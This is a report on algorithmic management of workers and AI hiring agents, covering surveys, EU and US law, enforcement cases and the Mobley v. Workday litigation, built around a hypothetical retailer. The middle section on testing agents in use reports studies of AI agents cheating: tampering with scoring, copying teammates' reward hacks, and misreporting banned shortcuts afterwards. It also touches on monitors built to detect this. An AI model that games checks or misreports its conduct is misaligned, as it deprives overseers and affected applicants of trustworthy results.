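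Among managers who used such tools, 60% thought their own decisions had improved, mainly because they had more information and could decide faster. Nearly two-thirds also had at least one concern. The most common was that nobody knew who was accountable for a wrong decision (28%), followed by being unable to understand the software's logic (27%) and poor protection of workers' health (27%). Managers have a reason to think well of their own decisions, so the 60% is weak evidence that those decisions improved. Their concern about accountability deserves more weight because they would normally be answerable for a wrong decision.

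### Effects on stress, injury and pay

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), a meta-analysis of 70 samples, provides the broadest evidence on stress. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (a correlation of 0.11) and slightly less job satisfaction (−0.10), while its correlation with performance was close to zero (−0.01). A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress between workers (0.11² ≈ 0.012). Monitoring in general therefore doesn't seem to do much harm, and there is even less evidence that it raises output, but these averages cover everything from time clocks to constant tracking.

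*Pain Points* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023) surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in the US. 41% said they had been injured at work there, and 69% had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. The survey had no comparison group doing the same work without the monitoring, so it can't separate the effect of the software from that of the lifting.

Pay is easier to study where drivers can get their own records. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK. After Uber let an algorithm vary fares and pay trip by trip, drivers' hourly earnings fell, they waited longer for work and their pay became less predictable. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. The drivers were a small group of volunteers, and other changes in the market may explain some of the difference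 between the two periods. The evidence is still unusually direct because it comes from trip records instead of drivers' impressions.

Software can also make work more predictable. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in 28 Gap clothing shops in the US, some of which adopted steadier shifts and an app for swapping them. Productivity rose by 5.1% in those shops. Their managers were trying to give people stable hours, with software to help, whereas many scheduling programs are designed to match staffing to expected customer numbers as closely as possible. The experiment therefore supports using an agent that treats stable hours as a goal, and a retailer should ask its vendor whether the agent offers that setting.

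### Amazon France and Foodinho

Amazon's French warehouses supplied the main European test of how closely an employer may watch its staff. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected two of them in November 2019 and fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023 for breaches of the GDPR. It objected to three indicators that Amazon drew from workers' handheld scanners:

- the "stow machine gun", which flagged items scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart while a worker was putting stock away;
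- "idle time", which flagged a scanner that had been inactive for more than ten minutes;
- "latency time", which covered the moments just before and after scheduled breaks.

PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports that the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, disagreed on all three in its ruling of 23 December 2025. The court accepted that very fast scans could reveal handling mistakes and that the first indicator didn't force anyone to work faster. It found the idle-time indicator proportionate because that indicator ignored shorter pauses.

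The court still upheld a fine of €15 million, mostly because Amazon had kept every indicator for 31 days without showing why it needed each one for that long. Amazon had also not contested that it failed to inform temporary workers properly and that its video surveillance had weaknesses. An employer that collects data lawfully can therefore still be fined for keeping it too long. If the retailer's agent plans shifts a week ahead, the retailer needs a separate reason to keep each till record for a month.

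In the Italian case, Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, gave its riders an "excellence" score, and riders with higher scores could book working hours first. The retailer's sales assistant lost her shifts through the same mechanism. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million for failing to explain the system adequately, ensure that the scores were accurate, or give riders a way to reach a person and contest a decision. Foodinho challenged the fine in the Italian courts.

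In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million over its handling of data on more than 35,000 riders. It had opened the investigation after a rider died in a road accident and the platform sent him a message deactivating his account. The Garante found that the app had passed riders' locations to other companies even when the riders weren't working. It ordered the company to rewrite its deactivation messages, involve people in decisions and stop using facial recognition to check riders' identities.

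The two cases are compatible because an employer has to justify both the measurement and the decision it leads to. The French court asked whether each indicator was too intrusive, and a ten-minute threshold was enough to satisfy it. That threshold would not have protected Amazon if it had used the indicator to allocate shifts automatically, which is the kind of use that concerned the Garante. The second Foodinho fine suggests that the first did not fix the problem.

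### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 turns much of what the Garante demanded into specific rules for companies that organise work through apps. About 43 million people in the EU work this way, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The directive makes it easier for people who are self-employed only on paper to claim employee status. It also covers the software that manages them:

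- Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and what data and criteria the systems use.
- They may not process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, or collect data while she isn't working or offering to work.
- A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.
- Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of significant decisions, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks.
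- At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their systems' decisions affect workers, with the involvement of workers' representatives.

Most of these rights also protect people who are genuinely self-employed. The rule on closing accounts is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, under which Uber could argue that its staff had looked at the case. But a company would still satisfy the rule if an employee approved 300 closures a day with little scrutiny of each.

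Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), which cites the news site EUobserver. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. Unions fear that some governments will use implementation to weaken existing labour law, according to EUobserver's own report, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026).

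Germany has the largest gap. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes how the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, had to urge the federal government to present a draft at all. It also describes subcontracting in food delivery, where one company's app directs a rider whom another company formally employs. The Bundesrat suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree. This would at least make the company that controls the software accountable for it.

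None of this helps the retailer's sales assistant, because a shop isn't a digital labour platform, even if its agent manages her much as Foodinho's managed its riders. The European Parliament voted in December 2025 to ask the European Commission for a law on algorithmic management in all workplaces, and the Commission had planned a Quality Jobs Act for late 2026 that might cover this. The OECD says the ideas under discussion include openness about the software, protection of workers' data and bans on collecting some of it. Any such law would take years to apply in shops. The case for one is good, because the directive's protections respond to how software manages people, and it is hard to see why they should cover only people who get their work through an app.

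### California's "No Robo Bosses" law

California has gone further for ordinary employees. The legislature passed a first bill, SB 7, in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message he objected that requiring employers to notify workers before using such systems was too burdensome, according to Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026). State Senator Jerry McNerney's replacement, SB 947, dropped that requirement. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027.

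The law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies on one primarily, CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) sets out what must happen:

1. A person checks the system's output against the data behind it or other relevant information, such as personnel files and witness interviews.
2. If she can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not rely on it.
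3. When the employer tells the employee of the decision, it also gives her a written notice that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the result, and whom she can contact.
4. The employee can ask for a description of her own data that the system used.

The "or" in the first step might allow the retailer's reviewer to approve the warning after only comparing the sales assistant's 73.5 with the attendance record. The two would match because the record contains the same error as the rating. She would find the mistake only if she asked the manager or the employee. CDF Labor Law, which represents employers, reads the law as requiring reviewers to look at the wider file, and doing so is safer.

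The bill also became weaker in the legislature, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. Amendments removed workers' right to sue for damages and replaced their right to a copy of 12 months of their data with a right to a description of it. The final text refers to "employees" instead of "workers" and no longer mentions deactivation. These changes appear to exclude drivers who work through apps as contractors. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law, with a penalty of $500 per violation. If the retailer unlawfully dismissed ten people and each dismissal counted as one violation, it would owe $5,000. The Labor Commissioner can also seek reinstatement, which is a far more serious threat.

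The law covers discipline and dismissal, so it probably doesn't cover the cut from 16 shifts to 12 unless that counts as discipline. The sales assistant loses $360 before the law protects her.

Newsom signed related bills on the same day. Employers will have to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff and may not use surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Johnson reports that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pressed for, after saying the outcome would affect their support for Newsom if he ran for president.

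### Warehouse quota laws

Since 2022, California's AB 701 has required large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of any quota that could lead to discipline. A quota may not prevent workers from taking their breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. A worker who thinks a quota has done so can ask for the last 90 days of data on her own speed. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

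In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses in the state written notice of their quotas. Amazon disputed the fine, saying that it had no fixed quotas. The commissioner considered that comparing workers with one another, without telling them what speed they need to reach, is exactly what the law was meant to stop. The same objection applies to agents that rank staff. Whether a worker falls in the bottom tenth depends on how fast everyone else works, so nobody can tell her in advance what speed she needs to reach.

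Rules on quotas have an advantage over rules on dismissal because they can prevent a bad measure from producing hundreds of bad ratings. But they cover only larger warehouses, so they may apply to the retailer's distribution centre and not to its shops, which use the same agent.

### What works councils and union contracts can require

Employees' representatives can negotiate over details too specific for a general law to settle, such as whether an agent calculates sales per hour using scheduled hours or hours worked. Their power varies by country.

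In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, the body that staff elect to represent them, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The council can also bring in an expert at the employer's expense to assess an AI system. But in January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there and so wasn't monitoring them.

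Spain requires all employers, not just delivery platforms, to tell the works council about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions. The council cannot hold up the system, as a German works council can, but a council that knew the formula could have spotted the double counting of absences before anyone lost a shift.

In the US, workers' protections depend heavily on whether they have a union. The Teamsters' contract with the parcel company UPS bars it from dismissing a driver solely because of GPS data, unless the driver was dishonest. This protection is narrower than SB 947's, but drivers can enforce it through their grievance procedure without waiting for a state official. SB 947 lets a union contract replace the law's protections if the contract says so explicitly and meets certain conditions. According to CDF Labor Law, these include terms on wages and working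 conditions and some protection from oversight by AI. A strong union could use this exemption to negotiate rules that suit its members better, but employers might press weaker unions to give up the law's protections.

For the retailer's shops, a useful agreement would cover these points:

- a list of the data the agent uses, with a date for deleting each kind;
- a same-day message to the employee about any absence or idle period that could lower her rating;
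- the exclusion of approved leave, breaks and disability adjustments from all calculations;
- a minimum number of hours that a low rating can't reduce;
- recalculation of every later rating and rota after a correction, with back pay for lost shifts;
- notice to the representatives before the vendor changes the model or the formula.

Almost two-thirds of the managers in the OECD's survey reported that their firms consulted workers or their representatives about such software. But when the union federation UNI Europa and a German foundation surveyed about 1,400 workers across Europe, UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* summed up the result as one in three "left in the dark". That fraction is only a rough guide, because the survey was small and came from a campaigning organisation. Both findings can be true, since a company can consult a few representatives without other workers hearing how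 the agent assigns their shifts.

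## Checking an agent in use and keeping records

Tests before launch don't establish how an agent will treat applicants later, because a vendor's update can change its results. The retailer can also change them, for example if a recruiter adds "prefer people who can start immediately" to the instructions or raises the cutoff from 60 to 65 in a busy week. Unlike an older scoring formula, which gives the same application the same score until someone edits it, an agent may give different scores, because hosted language models don't repeat their outputs exactly even at their least random setting. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, lists unannounced updates by the provider among the reasons.

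### Why a new model needs new tests

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results showing how much models differ. It gave agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated, for instance by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should have respected. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

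| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The table is good evidence that we can learn little about one model by testing another, even when both come from the same developer. The reports on the two Gemini 4 models are dated six days apart, yet one model cheated more than twice as often as the other. The figures are imprecise (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%). None of the tasks involved hiring, so the table can't be used to predict how often a hiring agent would cheat, for example by completing a form with an invented answer to an interview question that the applicant never reached.

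An agent's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% copied a teammate's cheat after seeing it accepted, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. These weren't hiring tasks either, but some recruiting products split the work between several sub-agents. If one sub-agent starts guessing at missing answers and the others read its guesses, correcting the guesses may not be enough, and the vendor may have to clear the sub-agents' shared memory.

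From January 2027, Colorado will require vendors to tell employers about "material updates". The Colorado General Assembly defines these to include new model parameters or default settings that are likely to affect the results materially. But the vendor only has to give notice "within a reasonable time", which could be after the update. A vendor that rents its model also may not know that the model has changed. The retailer should ask for a contract that guarantees two weeks' warning and lets it stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

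The retailer can then run last year's 2,000 applications through both versions. Suppose 70 of the 900 women lose their place under the new version and 30 others gain one, so 122 advance instead of 162. If the update were equally likely to move a woman up or down, a split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The retailer should make the same comparison for men to find out whether fewer of them advance too.

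This replay can't cover the interviews, because the new version might have asked different questions. Staff could test the interviews by phoning the agent and answering from scripts, including one in which the caller clearly offers to work weekends.

### What to record for each decision

The log should let someone reconstruct a decision long after everyone involved has forgotten it. For the applicant whose answer about weekends the agent misheard, it would contain:

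| Record | In her case | What someone can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The agent's version number and the name of its language model | Which other applicants the same version assessed |
| Instructions | Their full text, and the cutoff of 60 | Whether someone had changed the criteria |
| Inputs | Her form, the recording, the transcript and anything else the agent opened | Whether the agent had its facts right |
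| Steps | What each part of the agent passed to the next | Where the error entered |
| Output | A score of 57 and "cannot work at weekends" | What the agent reported |
| Human action | None; nobody opened her file | Whether a person made the decision |

The recording is the most important item here, because the transcript contains the same mistake as the score.

The agent's own explanation belongs under "output", since it may not reflect what drove the score. Models are also unreliable when asked about their conduct. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five models took banned shortcuts, and when asked afterwards, they said this was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A counterfactual test better shows why the applicant didn't get an interview, but the retailer can run one only if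 it kept the inputs.

Some researchers want more than a log. Kadaboina, for example, proposes that an agent attach a source to each important claim, in a standard format that an outside auditor can check. For the claim "cannot work at weekends", the record would hold the words quoted from the transcript and a digital fingerprint of the transcript, which would reveal any later change to it. An auditor could then detect a quotation that the agent made up, but not the misheard answer, because the quotation would match the faulty transcript.

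Kadaboina also writes that the EU, New York City and Colorado laws all require records that let an outside auditor re-run each decision. That overstates Colorado's law, which requires employers to keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance". These "may include" version identifiers and logs of changes.

Barach's counterfactual test could add a bias check to each record. It needs two scoring runs per decision, or 4,000 a year to cover all the retailer's applicants. That takes little computing, but the test also needs data on each applicant's protected characteristics or on close proxies for them. Barach found that correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups but did not close it, because seemingly neutral qualifications were correlated with group membership.

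### A working routine

A retailer of this size could manage the following:

| When | What the retailer does | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision | The system writes a log entry | Nobody, unless a question comes up |
| Weekly | Reruns 50 old applications on the live agent | The manager responsible for HR software |
| Monthly | Counts applications, failed and abandoned interviews, reviewers' overrides, and the share advanced, by sex and race | An HR analyst |
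| Before a new model, instruction or cutoff goes live | Replays last year's applications on both versions | The analyst and the vendor |
| Yearly | Pools the selection rates for each version and compares scores with new employees' performance | The head of HR and an outside auditor |

The weekly rerun is meant to detect unannounced updates. Suppose 5% of results normally change between runs, which is two or three of the 50. If the retailer investigates whenever eight or more change, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every six years. An update that altered one result in five would have about an 80% chance of triggering an investigation in the first week.

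Alarms should go to a named person who can switch the agent off without the hiring manager's permission, and to a deputy when that person is away. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends documenting who the reviewer is, what she may decide, what triggers her intervention, whom she contacts next and what happened when the system went wrong.

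### Why monthly figures miss the retailer's gap

Over a year, the retailer's agent advanced 22% of 1,000 men and 18% of 900 women, a gap that passed the usual test of statistical significance. In an average month, only about 83 men and 75 women apply. The standard error, which is the amount by which the gap would typically vary by luck, is then

√(0.201 × 0.799 × (1/83 + 1/75)) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points.

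The four-point gap is 0.6 standard errors, far short of the usual threshold of 1.96. In many months the women will do better than the men. An analyst who looked at each month separately could report "no significant difference" 12 times in a row while the agent disadvantaged women all year.

Pooling more months makes the gap easier to see:

| Period | Men | Women | Four-point gap in standard errors |
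|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 83 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Three months | 250 | 225 | 1.1 |
| Six months | 500 | 450 | 1.5 |
| One year | 1,000 | 900 | 2.2 |

Larger gaps can be detected sooner. The agent in the earlier example, which favoured people living near the shop, advanced 23% of white applicants and 15% of Black applicants. That gap is 1.3 standard errors after one month and 2.3 after three.

Pooling works only if the agent stays the same. If the vendor replaced the model in July, the yearly figure would average two different agents, and neither would have enough applicants to show a four-point gap. The retailer therefore depends heavily on the replay, which can compare two versions on the same 2,000 people in a day. Small samples are mostly a problem for smaller employers, since a company with a million applicants a year gets more of them in a day than the retailer gets in a year.

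### Early warning and false alarms

The retailer still needs monthly figures in case something goes badly wrong. In the earlier case, a model update leaves the agent advancing 22% of men and 10% of women, a 12-point gap. The table shows roughly how three alarm settings would perform.

| The alarm sounds when women trail men by more than | At least one false alarm in a year, if there is no real gap | Catches a 4-point gap in any one month | Catches a 12-point gap in the first month |
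|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 points (1 standard error) | 87% | 35% | 84% |
| 12.8 points (2 standard errors) | 24% | 8% | 45% |
| 19.2 points (3 standard errors) | 2% | 1% | 11% |

Every setting involves a trade-off. Checking every three months instead, with the alarm at two standard errors, would catch the 12-point gap 92% of the time and cut the yearly risk of a false alarm to 9%. But the agent would have been running for three months by the first check, and about 18 fewer women would have had interviews than at the old rate.

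Retesting the running total every month at the usual 5% threshold would still produce a false alarm for a fair agent in about one year in five.

Automated monitors involve the same choice. The AI Security Institute used a language model to read agents' activity and flag cheating, and revised this monitor several times to reduce false positives. The monitor may still miss cases, so the institute treats its counts as minimum estimates. A retailer whose vendor offers a similar monitor should ask how many known problems it missed, as well as how many alarms it raised.

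*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. In the usual test, the presumption is that the agent is fair, and a small employer will rarely have enough applicants to prove otherwise. That presumption is reasonable for a version with a good record. For a new version, the retailer could reverse it and keep the old version running until the replay shows that the new one treats each group at least as well.

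### When to stop the agent

The right setting also depends on what happens after an alarm. If every alarm shuts down hiring, managers will soon want fewer alarms. A milder response is to let the agent keep reading and interviewing but hold back its rejections until a recruiter has looked at them. The retailer rejects about 133 people a month, so at five minutes each this takes

133 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 11 hours.

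The most sensitive setting in the table would produce about two false alarms a year, which would take up 22 hours of a recruiter's time. That seems worth it for an 84% chance of catching a serious fault in its first month.

Some problems justify stopping the agent completely:

- the monthly gap exceeds three standard errors;
- the weekly rerun shows a large change that the vendor can't explain;
- the log is missing or incomplete, so nobody can check what the agent did;
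- the agent has merged two people's records or invented an answer;
- the agent has used information that the retailer told it to ignore.

The thresholds are a matter of judgment, but the retailer should write them down before launch, because a manager with 30 vacancies in December will find reasons to delay stopping the agent. Stopping it doesn't help people it has already rejected, so the retailer should use the log to find everyone assessed since the last check that found no problems and have a recruiter reconsider them, starting with jobs still open.

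### How long to keep the records

The minimum periods differ widely. Suppose the agent rejects an applicant on 3 March 2028:

| Law | What the employer must keep | Minimum period | Earliest deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Automatically generated logs under its control | Six months | September 2028 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance | Three years from the decision | March 2031 |
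| California's civil rights rules | Applications, selection criteria and automated-decision data, among others | Four years from the record or the decision, whichever is later | March 2032 |

The European Commission's page on Article 26 adds that the retention period must suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for an agent whose ratings affect a pay review a year later. The words "under its control" also matter, because the vendor may hold the logs of a hosted agent. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that the vendor must also keep its logs for at least six months, but the contract should give the retailer the right to a copy.

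California's rules, in force since October 2025, go furthest. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) requires employers to keep any data that goes into or comes out of the system, as well as data used to customise it for a particular employer. If the retailer uploaded the files of its best sales staff as examples, it would have to keep those too. The rules apply to employers with five or more employees and to software that merely "facilitates" a human decision.

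A company with shops in all three places would be safer setting retention periods by where each applicant is and deleting each kind of record on its own schedule. Keeping everything for four years would be risky in Europe, where the GDPR requires a reason for each period, as Amazon found when it kept its warehouse indicators for 31 days.

### The privacy cost

If the retailer kept records on its 2,000 applicants a year for four years, the period California requires, it would have files on 8,000 people, most of whom never worked there. The files would hold voice recordings, home addresses and reasons for rejection. To check for bias, the retailer also needs to know applicants' sex and race, which a thief or a prejudiced manager could misuse.

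California deals with this by requiring employers to collect the data and keep it separate. Employers must keep records of each applicant's race, sex and national origin, unless another law forbids it, but they may use them only for record-keeping or as part of a genuine affirmative action or non-discrimination plan. The form used to collect the data must be detachable from the application, and the data on people hired must stay out of their main personnel files. The California Civil Rights Council also lets employers keep statistical summaries instead of the original forms.

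The EU takes the opposite approach, allowing the use of sensitive data to detect bias only when "strictly necessary". Its data protection bodies had urged lawmakers to keep this limit, according to the National Law Review. The data must be deleted afterwards, which suits a single investigation better than ongoing monthly checks, and it is unclear how long an employer could keep ethnicity data for routine monitoring.

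Summaries reduce the risk but limit what the retailer can find out. Monthly totals are enough to calculate selection rates, but not for the replay, which requires data on which individuals changed places, or for a per-decision test such as Barach's. A workable compromise is to store sex and race in a separate file, linked to applications by a random code, and to give access only to the analyst, not to recruiters or the agent.

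### How many employers check their agents after launch

Very little is known about how many employers check their agents in use, because an employer that reviews its agent every month usually has no duty to publish what it finds. The only evidence here is indirect and comes from New York's yearly audits. Gerchick and colleagues found follow-up audits for only about half of the 2023 reports, and some of the follow-ups used old data. This suggests that even a legal duty to repeat a check every year doesn't ensure a fresh one. It doesn't measure how many employers check privately, and the employers in that group may be more careful than most because they had published at least one audit.

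Employers also have a reason not to test for bias, since a record of a disparity that nobody fixed could help a rejected applicant's case. California's rules give them a reason to test, because both evidence of anti-bias testing and the lack of it are relevant to a discrimination claim there. How recent the testing was and how the employer responded to the results are relevant too. A test from January would carry less weight if the vendor had replaced the model in June.

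## Working out who is liable: employer, vendor or both

In the earlier example, the retailer's agent favoured applicants who lived near the shop, and it advanced 23% of white applicants but 15% of Black applicants. A rejected applicant could try to sue the retailer that used the software, the vendor that built it, or both over that gap. US law is fairly clear that the retailer can be liable. The main question in Mobley v. Workday, which began in February 2023 and hasn't reached trial, is whether the vendor can be liable too.

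### The employer's own liability

Title VII, the federal job discrimination law, treats a hiring test as the employer's practice, no matter who designed it. The applicant has to identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with a smaller disparity.

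An employer cannot defend a discriminatory test by showing that it bought the test from someone else or that its final results are balanced. Suppose the store managers hire 60 of the 280 white applicants who reach them and 40 of the 120 Black applicants. The retailer has then hired 5% of each group (60 of 1,200 and 40 of 800). The Black applicants whom the agent screened out could still sue because, as Chang points out, the Supreme Court held in Connecticut v. Teal (1982) that a discriminatory step in a selection process is unlawful even when the overall result is balanced.

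Age claims are easier to defend because the employer only has to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is a lower bar than business necessity. In both kinds of case, though, the retailer has to justify decision rules that it probably can't inspect, so its defence depends on evidence from the vendor.

### What Mobley alleges

Derek Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers that rejected him. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out his allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. Mobley is Black and over 40, and he has anxiety and depression. From 2017, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and got none. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. He sent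 another application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. Software could have inferred his race and age from his résumé, which said that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

Workday denies that its tools discriminate. It says that they look only at job qualifications and that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

A hundred rejections are weaker evidence than they sound. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024: more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting and more than 27 million job offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had independently had that chance, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be

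0.924¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004.

An applicant with a 2% chance of success on each application would fail 100 times in a row about 13% of the time. With so many applications, many people of every race and age will have a record like Mobley's. His rejections were a good reason to investigate the software, but only data on how it scored other people could show that it discriminated.

### The July 2024 ruling: a vendor can be the employer's agent

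Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she found that it did not support any of his theories of why employment law should apply to a software company. He filed a more detailed version, and in July she let the disparate-impact claims proceed.

Her ruling depended on the word "agent", in its legal sense rather than its software sense. The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination apply to an "employer", which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere in the country had already held outside companies liable after an employer handed them work that employers traditionally do. In Spirt, for example, a benefits administrator used mortality tables that gave men higher retirement payments than women. If, as Mobley alleged, Workday's customers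 had handed it the job of rejecting applicants, Workday could be their agent in the same way.

Lin gave two examples of software companies that would not be agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and then rejects everyone over 40, neither the maker of the spreadsheet nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has taken part in choosing whom to hire.

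At the hearing, the judge asked Workday about a vendor that knows its software screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when its customers don't know. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Unless the vendor could be liable, it seemed that nobody would be. This is the best argument for the agency theory, but it applies only to intentional discrimination. In a disparate-impact case, the employer is liable whether or not it knew, so holding the vendor liable only adds a second defendant.

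The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against Mobley on several other points. It held that Workday was not an employment agency, because Workday did not find candidates for employers. It dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims because knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it. It also dismissed the claim that Workday had aided its customers' discrimination, because Mobley had not identified any customer that discriminated.

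### The age collective

In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley notify other people who might join his age discrimination claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. It covers them only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and did not recommend them. The employer must also have received that result, unless Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

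This group is a "collective", which people have to choose to join, and more than 15,000 have. At this first stage Mobley needed little more than a plausible claim that these people were in a similar position, and the only consequence was that they received a notice. Lin considered the group similar enough because the question of whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages people over 40 applied to everyone in it.

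Workday objected that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people, since "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" in that period. The figure counts every rejection on the platform, including those by human recruiters at companies that never switched on the AI features, so it doesn't measure how many people the AI turned down. Lin replied that a large number of possible victims was no reason to leave them uninformed. In July 2025 she extended the collective to applicants assessed by HiredScore, a product from a company Workday had bought the year before.

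### The rulings of 2026

The court decided several more disputes in 2026:

| When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Can job applicants, and not just employees, bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law? | Yes |
| 6 March | Had the plaintiffs shown enough connection with California to use its state law? | No, but they could try again |
| 29 May | Must Workday hand over its bias-testing data? | No |
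| 22 June | Did the rewritten complaint show that connection? | Yes |
| Reported 7 July | Can Workday appeal on the age question immediately? | No |

The first answer got the most attention, but Lin had already given it in a footnote in July 2024. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing sums up the March order as "not much, carry on". The first answer is still open to challenge. HR Dive (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts, the 7th and 11th Circuits, have held that the age law gives applicants no such claim. Lin instead followed a 2017 ruling from her own district. The 7th Circuit covers Illinois, so a 55-year-old rejected by the retailer's agent in Chicago couldn't bring this federal claim against anyone, while one rejected in San Francisco currently can.

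Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court refused an early appeal because it would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation". So employers may wait years for an appeals court to settle the matter.

The June ruling could let more people sue vendors under California's anti-discrimination law. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs, maintains and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this allegation was enough for Lin to let people who live and apply for jobs elsewhere use the law. If the retailer's vendor were based in San Francisco, a rejected applicant in Ohio might be able to sue the vendor under California law, even though her claim against the retailer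 would fall under federal and Ohio law.

### Workday's case against group treatment

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. A class is much more powerful than a collective, because it can include people who have never heard of the case. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and on the same day asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) describes both filings. Workday's main arguments are:

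- The case concerns three features built by two companies and trained on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- Recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent.
- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective, there is no evidence that the AI scored them at all.
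- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contains no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

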